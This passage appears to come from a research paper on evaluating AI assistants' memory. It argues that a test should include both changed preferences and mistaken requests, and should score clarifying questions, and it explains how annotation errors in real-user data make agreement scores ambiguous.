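A test of whether an assistant can tell changed preferences from mistaken requests needs to include both and count the questions the assistant asks. PersonaMem-v3 requires assistants to pick up emerging preferences early and drop expired ones, but an assistant could do both without ever recognising a mistaken request. In a test with 100 changed preferences and no mistakes, an assistant that always followed the latest request would get full marks. If 25 of the 100 requests were mistakes, it would score 75. An assistant that asked about every request could get all 100 right. With the penalties used above, its 100 questions would add up to a penalty of 20, compared with 25 for always following the latest request.

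A fair test would also include pairs of cases with identical records, where one user made a mistake and the other changed their mind. No assistant could tell the two apart without asking, so the test should reward a well-timed question and penalize a needless one.

Scores from real users are harder to interpret because their recorded answers may contain errors. A 20% error rate could explain all the verdicts that failed to repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. In that case, an assistant that knew exactly what the participants preferred would match only 80% of their recorded verdicts. If the participants had instead changed their preferences and made no errors, an assistant that tracked those changes perfectly would match every verdict. A score of 80% could therefore mean that the assistant was always right or that it was wrong one time in five. The developer could find out which by asking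 participants some of the same questions twice in one sitting.
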